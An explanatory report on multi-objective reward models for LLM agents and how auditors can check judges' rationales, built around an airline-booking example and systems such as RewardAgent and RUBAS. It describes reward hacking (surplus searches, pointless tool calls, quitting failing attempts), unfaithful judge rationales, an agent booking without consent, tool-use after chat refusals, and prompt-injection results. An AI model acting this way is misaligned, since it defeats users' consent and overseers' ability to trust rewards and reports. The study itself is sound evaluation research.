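# Multi-objective reward models for LLM agents and the auditability of their rationales

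## How a reward trains an agent, and what it means to audit one

A large language model (LLM) agent works on a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a booking system, and reading the results until it is ready to answer. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in the higher-graded attempts more likely. A multi-objective reward grades each attempt on several qualities, or axes, such as factuality, instruction-following, efficiency and safety. It then combines the grades into the single number that training uses, a step called aggregation.

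Some scoring systems are language models that write out reasons for their scores. Developers tend to think this makes scoring more open. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026), for instance, describes its scoring model's written output as a "transparent and granular assessment" of an agent's work. An auditor, meaning anyone who has to check what a training run actually rewarded, needs to know how far to trust such reasons. That depends on where the score comes from and what happens to it afterwards.

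### One booking, four attempts

Suppose a user asks an airline's agent to book a refundable flight from Lisbon to Oslo on 14 March for less than €400. The model being trained, which researchers call the policy, reasons for a few lines, calls a flight-search tool, reads the fares, looks up the refund rules, makes a booking and writes a closing message. *DR Tulu* (2025), a project that trains agents to research questions, describes the same loop in general terms. At each step the model picks an action, such as thinking, calling a tool or answering. The system runs any tool call and adds the result to what the model can read, and the loop ends when the model answers. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer.

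The airline also requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit "yes" from the user before changing the booking database. This rule comes from *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for customer-service agents.

Suppose the policy tries the task four times, with these results:

| Attempt | Fare is refundable | Price is under €400 | User said yes before booking | Closing message misstates the booking | Score |
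|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | no | 1 |
| B | yes | yes | no | yes (wrong departure time) | 0.5 |
| C | no | yes | yes | yes (calls the ticket refundable) | 0.5 |
| D | no | no | no | yes (wrong price) | 0 |

The four middle columns form a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one task. A criterion is a single requirement that an output meets or fails. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common way to turn such a list into a score. Desirable properties carry positive weights $w_k$ and undesirable ones negative weights, and a language model marks each criterion as present ($g_k = 1$) or absent ($g_k = 0$). The reward is then

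$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

Here the first three criteria each have a weight of 1, and the misstatement has a weight of −1. Attempt B earns credit for the refundable fare and the price but not for the other two criteria, so its reward is 2/4. Attempt C also gets 2/4, for a different pair of criteria.

### From four scores to one update

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, compares several attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage:

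$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

The booking scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have a mean of 0.5 and a sample standard deviation of about 0.41. The advantages are therefore about 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22. In the basic version of the method, every token (a word or piece of a word) that the policy wrote in attempt A carries the advantage 1.22, and training makes all of them more likely in similar circumstances. It makes the tokens of attempt D less likely. For each token, GRPO maximises

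$$\min(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A),$$

where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy made the attempt. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a token from attempt A stops earning anything extra once its probability has risen by a fifth. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model.

Attempts B and C both have an advantage of zero, so their scores don't move the policy. One bought the right ticket without permission, and the other got permission for the wrong ticket. The update treats them alike because combining each attempt's rewards into one score had already lost the difference. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traces further losses of this kind to the usual practice of summing rewards before GRPO rescales them.

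The advantage also doesn't reflect the absolute level of the scores. Four attempts scoring 0.6, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.5 would get the same advantages as the four bookings. If all the attempts in a group score the same, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that the policy then learns nothing from the group.

Attempt A's advantage of 1.22 assumes that the code divides by the sample standard deviation, which is calculated using one less than the number of attempts. The worked examples of Liu and colleagues follow this convention. The formula that Wang and colleagues print uses the full number of attempts, which would give an advantage of about 1.41. Some variants do not divide by the standard deviation, which would give 0.5.

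A reward based only on the final outcome often gives too little information for training on long tasks. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit to individual steps, puts agent trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns. It notes that under such a reward, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions that follow it. An agent that fails only at the last step also gets the same reward as one that failed from the start.

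### Where the score comes from

A reward model scores a policy's output for use in training. A judge is a language model that scores outputs, compares them or checks criteria. Some tasks need neither, because an ordinary program can check the result. The table shows the records that four scoring methods might produce for attempt B, the right ticket without permission.

| Source of the score | Score | Record for attempt B |
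|---|---|---|
| Program's check | 1 | Expected and actual database entries, which match; the required price, present in the closing message |
| Trained model that outputs a number | 0.8 | The number |
| Judge that writes before it scores | 0.5 | "The agent found a suitable fare but booked it before the user agreed, and gave the wrong departure time." Then the number |
| Judge with a rubric | 0.5 | Four criteria with their weights, a yes or no for each, and the sum |

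The program's perfect score is realistic. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of the benchmark that supplied the confirmation rule, scores an agent by multiplying two results, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required facts. Anyone can rerun this check and get the same answer. But Yao and colleagues concede that an agent may score 1 without succeeding, for example if it processes a return without the user's confirmation. *τ-bench* is a test, but the same check could be used as a training reward, and it would then score attempts A and B equally.

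A scalar reward model, which outputs a single number, learns from human comparisons. People rank several responses to a prompt, and training fits the model so that the probability of preferring response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The formula depends only on differences between scores, so a score of 0.8 means little on its own. An auditor who has the model can feed it altered bookings and see how the score changes, but the record alone doesn't show whether the missing confirmation affected the score.

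A judge that writes before it scores produces a rationale, the reasons it gives for its verdict (a score or a choice). Fan and colleagues' model does this for agent trajectories, writing an analysis and a critique before giving a score between 0 and 1. The rationale for attempt B in the table contains two factual complaints that an auditor can check against the trajectory, but no explanation of why they lower the score by half a point rather than a tenth.

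The rubric answers that question, at least in principle. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write that rubrics divide an evaluation into "interpretable, auditable components". How auditable they are depends on how the criteria are combined and what the judge reads. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which trains models on medical and scientific questions, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. The training then combines them either explicitly, with a formula, or implicitly, by having the judge weigh them and give one overall score. An outsider can redo the calculation only in the explicit version. In *DR Tulu*, the rubric score applies to the final response, and a judge that saw only attempt B's closing message could not tell that the agent never asked.

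Large developers use judges on whole trajectories. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using simple programs for tasks that are easy to verify and a generative judge with rubric-guided data for the rest. The company dropped scalar reward models when training this family. An itemised reward also has weaknesses, including reward hacking, in which a policy raises the measured reward without improving what the reward is meant to measure.

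### The judge's reasons and the agent's reasons

Attempt B involves two pieces of reasoning that are easy to confuse. The policy may have written "The user seems to be in a hurry, so I will book now" just before it called the booking tool. That line is part of the trajectory, so the judge can read it as evidence. The judge's sentence about booking before the user agreed comes later and bears on the score. This report uses "rationale" only for the judge's reasoning.

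The agent's text and the judge's critique are easy to confuse because the same network can write both. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the policy also acts as the judge, and training improves it at both jobs together. Judges may also write private reasoning before the critique, which adds another text to the audit record.

Several well-known experiments found that models rely on hints in a question without mentioning them in their reasoning. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a study of LLM judges, treats those experiments as a parallel line of work. The experiments give reason to suspect that judges do the same, but evidence about a model's reasoning doesn't automatically apply to a judge's rationales, so those need to be tested themselves.

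### Four questions for an auditor

An auditor who opens the file on attempt B can ask:

1. Can each axis be seen separately?
2. Are the rationale's claims true?
3. Did the stated reasons produce the score?
4. Can the training reward be recomputed from the record?

A file can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. The question about axes looks like the easiest, and the rubric in the example passes by showing price, refundability, confirmation and accuracy side by side. But a visible score may have had no effect on the total. In the airline task of *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which LLMs build agents, a judge scores the agent's compliance with company policy, and the system records that score but gives it a weight of zero. A reader who saw only the list of scores could easily conclude that compliance counted toward the total.

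A rationale is sound if its claims are true of the output and support the verdict. An auditor can check whether the claims are true by reading the trajectory. If the judge had written that attempt B's ticket was non-refundable, the fare rules in the tool results would show that this was false. Checking soundness on a trajectory of a hundred turns takes some work, but it doesn't require access to the judge.

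A rationale is faithful if it states the reasons that actually produced the score, which is much harder to establish. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which predates LLM judges, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Soundness is stricter than plausibility, because a convincing rationale can be false, but a sound rationale can still be unfaithful.

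Suppose the judge lowers attempt B's score because the trajectory is short, and has learned to add a true criticism afterwards. The rationale "The agent booked before the user agreed" is then sound but unfaithful. An auditor could test for this by inserting a confirmation exchange into the trajectory, keeping its length the same, and rerunning the judge several times. If the score stays at 0.5, the missing "yes" probably had little effect on it. A rationale can also be faithful but false, as when a judge misreads the fare code and deducts half a point because it treats the ticket as non-refundable.

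A judge that writes its reasons before its verdict may not have based the verdict on them. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* that a judge can pick a winner on length or style and then write findings on each criterion to match. When they further trained a judge that compares pairs of answers, rewarding only the correct final choice, its accuracy on that choice rose from 72.75% to 74.93%, but its accuracy on the individual criteria fell from 58.62% to 54.28%.

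The remedy was to supply good reference rubrics during training and reward the judge for agreeing with a second model, which sees one criterion at a time and never sees the final choice. Accuracy then reached 65.75% on the criteria and 76.68% on the final choice. The judge evaluated single answers rather than agent trajectories, and the measurements concern the soundness of its written evaluation. Better findings on each criterion make that evaluation more accurate, but they don't prove that the judge based its choice on them.

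Recomputing the reward depends mostly on having kept the right records. For attempt B, the four verdicts, the weights and the formula are enough to reproduce the reward of 0.5. Reproducing the advantage of zero also requires the scores of attempts A, C and D, and the version of GRPO used. Recomputing these values would not reveal a mistaken verdict. If the judge had wrongly marked the fare as non-refundable, the arithmetic would reproduce the same wrong reward.

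With implicit aggregation, the auditor has no arithmetic to repeat and has to rerun the judge, which may still give a different number with the same weights, prompt and sampling settings. Rerunning the agent is even harder. Zhang warns that feeding a saved text back into a model is not the same as resuming its exact internal state, and that neither restores the outside world, where the €362 fare may be gone by tomorrow. The judge can avoid that problem by scoring a saved trajectory again, which doesn't require a new booking.

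DeepSeek already records some of what an auditor would need. It logs every token its models generate in their training attempts so that interrupted work can resume, and *DeepSeek-V4* notes that a fully deterministic system could regenerate the same text from a stored random seed. An auditor would need those logs kept after training, along with the judge's output and the weights.

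## RewardAgent: separate checks for factuality and instruction-following

A simple way to grade several qualities separately is to train a reward model that outputs a score for each. RewardAgent, which researchers at Tsinghua University released in February 2025, adds checks to such a model. It looks up disputed facts and runs small programs before it gives a score. It is an agent in that it uses tools while judging, but it judges finished answers, and its developers did not test it on agent trajectories.

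### One number per quality

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train a model that learns overall preference and individual qualities together. A language model turns a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a list of numbers, $f(x,y)$. A preference head, which is a small layer on top, converts that list into one overall score. An attribute head converts the same list into five scores, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Training minimises the average of

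$$-\log \sigma\big(w_S^\top f(x,y_c) - w_S^\top f(x,y_r)\big) + \lVert W_M^\top f(x',y') - \mathbf{r} \rVert^2 .$$

The left-hand term is the comparison loss used to train scalar reward models, where $y_c$ is the answer that people chose and $y_r$ is the one they rejected. The right-hand term is small when the five predicted scores are close to the ratings $\mathbf{r}$. The two terms can use different data, which helps because attribute ratings are scarce. HelpSteer2, the human-rated dataset in these experiments, has only 20,000 samples.

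The attribute ratings made the most difference on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers trained reward models on one set of prompts, used those models to train a small policy on another set, and graded the policy's answers with a larger "gold" reward model. When an ordinary preference model supplied the reward, the answers' scores for complexity and verbosity rose, while their scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. With the jointly trained model, all five scores rose, and so did the gold score. The five scores came from the jointly trained model's own attribute head, so the gold score is more independent evidence. When the researchers built the reward models on the larger Mistral 7B, the ordinary one showed no clear sign of this reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts, although the joint one still did better.

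The likely explanation is that comparisons alone don't teach a model why people chose an answer. If longer answers usually win, the model can use length as a proxy for quality. Predicting correctness and verbosity separately forces the model to represent them separately. Zhang and colleagues found that the preference head alone did about as well as the average of both heads. This complicates auditing, because the five attribute scores can improve a reward without being part of it.

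Attribute scores also leave a lot unexplained. A low correctness score, for example, doesn't show which sentence is false. ArmoRM, the preference scorer inside RewardAgent, rates 19 qualities and uses a second network to choose their weights from the prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that this makes bias visible. If a developer saw that a score was 40% helpfulness and 60% length, they could change the weights.

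Looking inside the model hasn't filled that gap so far. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) divided the scores of ArmoRM and another reward model into contributions from their internal components, then swapped components' activity between better and worse answers to see which swaps changed the score. The contributions did not predict the effects of the swaps, with an average rank correlation of −0.027 for ArmoRM and −0.256 for the other model.

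### How RewardAgent scores an answer

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, add the results of the checks to ArmoRM's score:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y).$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the preference score, $A_x$ is the set of checks the system selects for instruction $x$, and $a_i$ is the result of check $i$. All the weights are 1.

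Suppose a user writes, "In at most 40 words, and without commas, say who first reached the South Pole and when." Answer A is "Roald Amundsen's Norwegian party reached the South Pole on 14 December 1911." Answer B is well written, has no commas and names Amundsen, but it is 55 words long and gives the date as 17 January 1912, when Robert Scott's party arrived.

A language model called the router first reads the instruction and a short description of each check. It should select the factuality check if an answer is likely to contain factual claims, and the constraint check if the instruction sets requirements such as length or format. This instruction needs both checks.

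The factuality check compares the two answers, since verifying every claim in each would take many searches. A language model identifies the most significant contradiction between them, here the date, and writes a search query to resolve it. The evidence comes from the model's own memory by default, or from Google. The model then scores both answers against that evidence. Suppose A gets 1 and B gets 0.

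For the constraint check, a language model lists the explicit requirements and writes a Python function for each one. The function takes the answer as its only input and returns true or false. If the code crashes, the model uses the error message to revise it. The score is the share of requirements that the answer meets, so A scores 1, while B scores 0.5 because it is too long. The check covers only "hard" constraints that code can test, and ArmoRM handles matters such as tone.

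| | Preference | Factuality | Constraints | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.11 | 1 | 1 | 2.11 |
| Answer B | 0.15 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

The preference scores here are invented, but the gap between them is realistic. Nadaf found average gaps of 0.02 to 0.10 between paired answers when he gave ArmoRM's 19 qualities equal weight. ArmoRM normally varies those weights, so this is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that with every weight at 1, a failed check usually outweighs the preference score, which mostly serves to break ties. (GDPO, covered later, deals with combining rewards that have different scales.)

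### Early results

Peng and colleagues tested RewardAgent on pairs of answers, counting how often it gave the better one a higher score. In two of the benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the paired answers differ in factual correctness. In the hard part of RM-Bench, the correct answer is concise and the wrong one is detailed, so models that favour length tend to choose the wrong one. The team built a third benchmark, IFBench, from 444 instructions with several constraints each. In its hard part, the worse answer breaks only one constraint.

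| Accuracy (%) | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench | IFBench, hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 34.6 | 51.9 | 59.5 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o mini as a judge | 15.0 | 51.9 | 51.9 | 45.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 as a judge | 50.1 | 74.4 | 64.0 | 69.1 |
| RewardAgent, evidence from memory | 60.2 | 68.2 | 78.0 | 72.5 |
| RewardAgent, evidence from Google | 59.7 | 60.7 | 76.1 | 70.3 |

Both RewardAgent rows use GPT-4o mini for the checks, so the system did far better than either of its main components. All of these models are old now, so the figures are most useful as evidence about the design.

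The gains seem to come from the separate steps. When the researchers replaced the factuality check with a single prompt that scored each answer directly, accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 73.1% to 54.0%. Replacing the constraint check in the same way cut accuracy on IFBench from 75.5% to 60.4%.

The router was a weak point, especially in a version built on the small Llama 3 8B model. That version scored 52.9% on JudgeBench, barely better than guessing. When the researchers bypassed the router and ran only the factuality check, the score rose to 73.1%.

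RewardAgent also picked better answers than ArmoRM in best-of-n selection, in which a policy writes several answers and a reward model chooses one. Here the policies wrote 32 answers to each trivia question or constrained instruction.

The team also used RewardAgent to prepare data for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 instructions, and the reward system's highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each instruction formed a pair. Before DPO, the model scored 54.8% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. Its score fell to 51.6% after training on ArmoRM's pairs but was 55.3% with RewardAgent's, so the factuality check mainly prevented a loss on this test. On IFEval, which tests instruction-following, the score rose from 43.3% to 52.7% with ArmoRM and 58.2% with RewardAgent.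 RewardAgent's advantage was less consistent when the answers came from an existing dataset, where ArmoRM's pairs gave slightly better results on three of seven benchmarks.

### Judges that learn to use tools

RewardAgent follows a fixed sequence of prompts. Later systems train the judge to decide for itself when to use a tool. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OpenReward*, train a judge that compares two long answers, searching Wikipedia, arXiv or medical papers as it goes. They use GRPO with the reward

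$$R = R_{\text{EM}} + \operatorname{sign}(R_{\text{EM}})\,\lambda\,R_{\text{tool}},$$

where $R_{\text{EM}}$ is positive if the judge picks the right answer and $R_{\text{tool}}$ rewards a suitable choice of tool. The judge earns the tool reward only when its verdict is correct. Without any tool reward, it stopped searching and guessed. When it could earn the tool reward despite a wrong verdict, it searched far too much, a small case of reward hacking inside the judge itself.

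OpenReward reached 91.3% accuracy on its own three test sets, compared with 63.2% for Claude Opus 4.1 with search tools. On outside benchmarks, it averaged 78.5%, only slightly above the 78.1% average of a judge without tools.

How Hu and colleagues made their data may explain part of this difference. A language model answered each question twice, once with a source document and once without, and they labeled the answer written with the document as better. Nobody checked the facts in each pair. On the medical questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 without tools agreed with these labels only 33% of the time, well below chance. It may have preferred fluent but unsupported answers, or the labels may partly reflect traces of the document that have little to do with quality. In one published pair, an answer begins with a statement that "the provided information" does not cover the question, which gives a judge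 a clue without any search. But such clues can't account for the whole result, because a judge trained on the same pairs without tools reached only 68%.

The published example of OpenReward's reasoning also offers limited reassurance, because the stated reason for the verdict barely uses the evidence the judge found. Asked to compare two answers about foreign influences on Romanian culture, the judge searches Wikipedia and finds material on Slavic influences, which it calls consistent with answer A. It then chooses A for being "more detailed and specific", which it could have judged without searching.

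Code offers firmer evidence. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, train a judge to write and run Python while it evaluates answers. It beat judges that reason only in text by up to 7.7% when comparing pairs. For prompts about safety or general helpfulness, however, the training gives full reward only if the judge does not use the tool, so an auditor should expect no executed code supporting those verdicts.

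### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

All of these systems judge a policy's final output. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, also score the reasoning that comes before it. They found that models trained heavily for reasoning made more factual errors. On one test of telling true answers from false ones, DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6% and its reasoning-trained counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, scored 51.8%. They read 200 cases that only DeepSeek-V3 got right and traced most of DeepSeek-R1's errors there to false steps in its reasoning.

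Their method splits the policy's reasoning into sentences and compares each one with Wikipedia passages supplied with the question. A sentence gets 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{\text{factuality}}(z_j),$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $z_1, \dots, z_N$ are the sentences.

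The sentence scores then change the training update directly. Suppose an attempt reaches a wrong answer in four sentences, of which two are supported, one is neutral and one is contradicted. If its reward of 0.25 gives it an advantage of −0.8, ordinary GRPO would make every token less likely. Li and Ng reverse the sign for the two supported sentences, so training makes those more likely and the other two less likely. A false sentence in a successful attempt likewise gets a negative advantage.

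Training a 7-billion-parameter model this way raised its score on the same true-or-false test from 48% to 83%. Ordinary training would have produced some of that gain, but the method also beat a version of GRPO that added the factuality scores to the reward without reversing any signs.

An auditor can check each sentence's label against the passages. However, a true statement that the passages don't mention counts as neutral, and a supported sentence may have played no part in reaching the answer. The method also needs the relevant passages in advance, and the researchers did not apply it to tool calls.

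### What an auditor can re-check

Peng and colleagues say that their design makes the final reward more interpretable. It does produce much more checkable material than a list of attribute scores, if the developer saves that material.

| Step | What an auditor can re-check | What could go wrong unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the checks | The router's selection, against the instruction | A necessary check never runs and so leaves no evidence |
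| Finding differences | The contradiction, against both answers | Both answers contain the same mistake |
| Gathering evidence | The queries and any retrieved text | The model "remembers" something false |
| Listing constraints | The list, against the instruction | The list omits a requirement |
| Running the code | The script, by rerunning it | The script works but tests the wrong thing |
| Scoring preference | ArmoRM's score, by rerunning the model | The score reflects length or style |

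The constraint check is the easiest to audit because anyone can read the script and run it again. The repair step catches only code that fails to run, so a script meant to ban commas could search for the word "comma" instead and approve almost everything, but a reader would quickly spot the mistake.

Factuality checks are harder to audit. When the evidence comes from Google, an auditor can read the retrieved text and see whether it establishes the date. By default, the evidence is more text from the same language model, so there is no source to consult. The more auditable Google version was 7.5 percentage points less accurate on JudgeBench. Peng and colleagues suggest that the search results may have contained irrelevant material.

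The check covers only differences between the answers, so each answer's factuality score depends partly on the other answer. If answer A had given the same wrong date as answer B, there would have been no contradiction to check. An auditor therefore needs both answers to interpret either score.

The factuality check produces a short rationale, but the prompt places it after the two scores, so it cannot have influenced them. The rationale may still be sound, and an auditor can compare it with the evidence. The article describes factuality scores from 0 to 1, while the prompt in its appendix specifies scores from 1 to 10. Without rescaling, factuality would far outweigh the other parts of the reward, so anyone recomputing the reward would need to consult the released code.

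None of this material covers what an agent did before it answered, so in the airline example RewardAgent would miss that attempt B booked without permission. RUBAS, the next case, checks tool calls for safety.

Even a reward that depends on tool calls may verify little about them. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for language models, includes a search agent that can earn a positive reward only after at least two successful tool calls. The developers added this rule to stop the agent from answering from memory. They acknowledge that the rule checks only that the calls ran, so an agent can still make two pointless searches and give an answer it already knew. They look for such cases by reading the trajectories.

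## RUBAS: checking tool use for safety and helpfulness

A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may still carry it out with a tool. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested this with 2,304 prompts and found that refusals in chat were a poor predictor of behaviour with tools. In the worst case, a model used tools to carry out 66% of the requests it had refused in chat.

RUBAS, a training method that researchers at Tsinghua University and Huawei published in June 2026, scores the whole trajectory, so it can catch such actions. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, divide the score into four axes:

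| Axis | What it covers | Example of a criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-use safety | Which tools the agent calls, how often and in what order | Never calls a named tool |
| Argument safety | The inputs it gives to tools | Payment is at most 1,000 |
| Response safety | The final message | Refuses the request |
| Helpfulness | Completion of a permissible task | The tool's reply reports success |

### From criteria to a reward

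OpenAI's GPT-5.1 writes both the training tasks and their rubrics. For a risky task, it receives a type of harm, such as financial loss, and a way agents fail, such as giving a tool an out-of-range value. It writes a user request and sets up simulated tools to match. It then fills in a rubric template using information hidden from the agent, such as the data inside the simulated tools. The system discards any rubric that refers to a nonexistent tool parameter.

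Ordinary code checks every criterion except refusal. It compares the agent's tool calls with a list, tests numbers against limits and searches text for patterns. A small safety model called Qwen3Guard detects refusals, because keyword rules can misclassify a clarifying question as a refusal.

The score for axis $i$ and the rubric reward are

$$r_i = 2\,\frac{\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,c_{ij}}{\sum_j \alpha_{ij}} - 1, \qquad R_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

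Here $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the trajectory meets criterion $j$ of axis $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\alpha_{ij}$ is that criterion's weight within the axis, and $w_i$ is the axis's weight. An axis scores 1 if the trajectory meets all of the axis's criteria, 0 if it meets half of them by weight, and −1 if it meets none.

Suppose an agent books the flight from Lisbon to Oslo, and the axes have illustrative weights of 3, 2, 1 and 2. The agent calls only permitted tools, in the right order. It keeps the price under €400 but sends the user's passport number to the search tool, which doesn't need it. Its closing message is safe. The booking succeeds, but the ticket is non-refundable.

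| Axis | Weight | Criteria met | Axis score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use safety | 3 | 100% | 1 | 3 |
| Argument safety | 2 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Response safety | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Helpfulness | 2 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The reward is (3 + 0 + 1 + 0)/8 = 0.5, so good tool choices have partly offset the leaked passport number. *AgentBoundary* (2026), a safety benchmark for tool-using agents, avoids such trade-offs by reporting task success, unsafe behaviour and excessive refusal separately.

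RUBAS limits them in two ways. A developer can mark a criterion as strict, so that breaking it gives the whole axis a penalty score, although the article doesn't state the size of the penalty. The axis weights also depend on the type of task:

| Axis | Harmful task | Sensitive task (legitimate but risky) | Benign task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use safety | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Argument safety | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
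| Response safety | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Helpfulness | 0 | 2.5 | 3 |

With these weights, the axis scores in the flight example would give a reward of 0.92 if the task were labeled harmful, 0.47 if sensitive and 0.22 if benign. An auditor therefore needs the task's label to recompute the reward.

The training reward adds two penalties:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{rubric}} + R_r & \text{if the attempt finishes,}\\ -0.5 & \text{if it runs out of tokens.}\end{cases}$$

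$R_r$ is −0.6 if the agent's final response contains no reasoning, and 0 otherwise. Loye and colleagues write that without this penalty, the policy might drop its reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety constraints. The flight attempt's reward would fall from 0.5 to −0.1 if its reasoning were blank. The fixed score for unfinished attempts creates an incentive not to finish a failing attempt, since one that meets no criteria gets −1 if it finishes but only −0.5 if it runs until the limit. Loye and colleagues don't report a policy exploiting this.

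The reasoning penalty keeps some text in the trajectory for an auditor to read, but the reward doesn't check what that text contains. In one published test, a user asks a phone agent to clear unnecessary files and apps. Models trained with three of the other methods delete a camera app and a banking app. The RUBAS model asks which apps to remove, and Loye and colleagues write that it "detects the risk and asks for confirmation". But its reasoning gives no sign that it recognised a risk. The stated reason for asking is that no tool can report app sizes, so the user will have to name the apps. This is wrong, because the search tool used by the other models returns each app's memory use.

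### What training achieved

The training set had 2,353 tasks, of which 2,000 were harmful, 235 sensitive and 118 benign. Loye and colleagues trained three models with GRPO, using eight attempts per task, and compared RUBAS with four other methods:

- **Rule** gives a reward of 1 or 0. On a harmful task, the agent must refuse and call no tools. On a benign task, any tool call is enough.
- **GuardModel** uses Qwen3Guard's verdict on whether the final response is safe.
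- **SFT** (supervised fine-tuning) trains the model to imitate safe trajectories.
- **DPO** trains on pairs of the best and worst responses, as scored by RUBAS.

In the next table, "Risk" is the average score on four safety benchmarks (lower is better). The benchmarks cover malicious requests, general unsafe behaviour and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent to follow. "Calls" is accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of ordinary tool use.

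| Risk / calls (%) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.7 / 83.7 | 54.8 / 85.3 | 37.1 / 68.4 |
| Rule | 24.2 / 80.8 | 26.4 / 81.2 | 24.6 / 0.0* |
| GuardModel | 26.0 / 79.2 | 27.7 / 82.3 | 20.7 / 0.0* |
| SFT | 39.1 / 57.6 | 38.1 / 57.0 | 36.8 / 65.0 |
| DPO | 37.6 / 60.7 | 11.8 / 0.2* | 6.9 / 0.0* |
| RUBAS | 15.9 / 79.5 | 24.8 / 82.5 | 28.2 / 71.0 |

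*Degenerate: the model mostly repeated text or failed to call tools.

On Qwen3-8B, RUBAS cut risk far more than any other method but lowered the function-calling score by about four points, and 47.3% of direct prompt injections still succeeded. On Qwen3-14B, it beat the much simpler Rule reward by only 1.6 points. This gap could be noise, because the team repeated training with new random seeds only when a run degenerated. GLM-4.7-Flash improved by 8.9 points overall but did not improve against direct prompt injection.

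The degenerate runs show why a safety score needs a measure of usefulness beside it. After DPO training, GLM-4.7-Flash had the lowest risk in the table, 6.9%, because it couldn't call tools at all. Two more training runs with different seeds also failed. The comparison is a little unfair to DPO, since all of DPO's training pairs came from Qwen3-8B and may have suited the other two models poorly.

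The Rule baseline may also be weaker than the method it came from. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent facing an ambiguous request must get the user's confirmation before it uses a sensitive tool. Loye and colleagues left out the check for a confirmation request, the kind of check that could catch attempt B in the airline example, where the agent booked without permission. RUBAS's published template can require one tool to run before another, but it has no field for the user's consent, so it would catch attempt B only if asking for confirmation were itself a tool call or if the rubric banned the booking tool.

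Loye and colleagues also retrained with one axis missing at a time. The safety score here is 100 minus average risk.

| Axis removed | Safety | Function calling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 79.5 |
| Response safety | 72.1 | Almost unchanged |
| Tool-use safety | 78.4 | Almost unchanged |
| Argument safety | 90.3 | 75.7 |
| Helpfulness | Slightly higher | 77.4 |

Response safety, the axis that contains the refusal criterion, mattered most. It carries 2.5 of the 6 units of weight on a harmful task, so the only verdict that comes from a model can strongly affect the reward. Removing argument safety made the model safer on these benchmarks but worse at using tools, so an axis's name doesn't reliably indicate its effect.

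Letting GPT-5.1 choose the axis weights for each task made little difference. Fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher, and function-calling scores differed by no more than a point in either direction. Fixed weights are also easier to audit because there is only one short table to check.

### ATLAS: a judge scores the criteria

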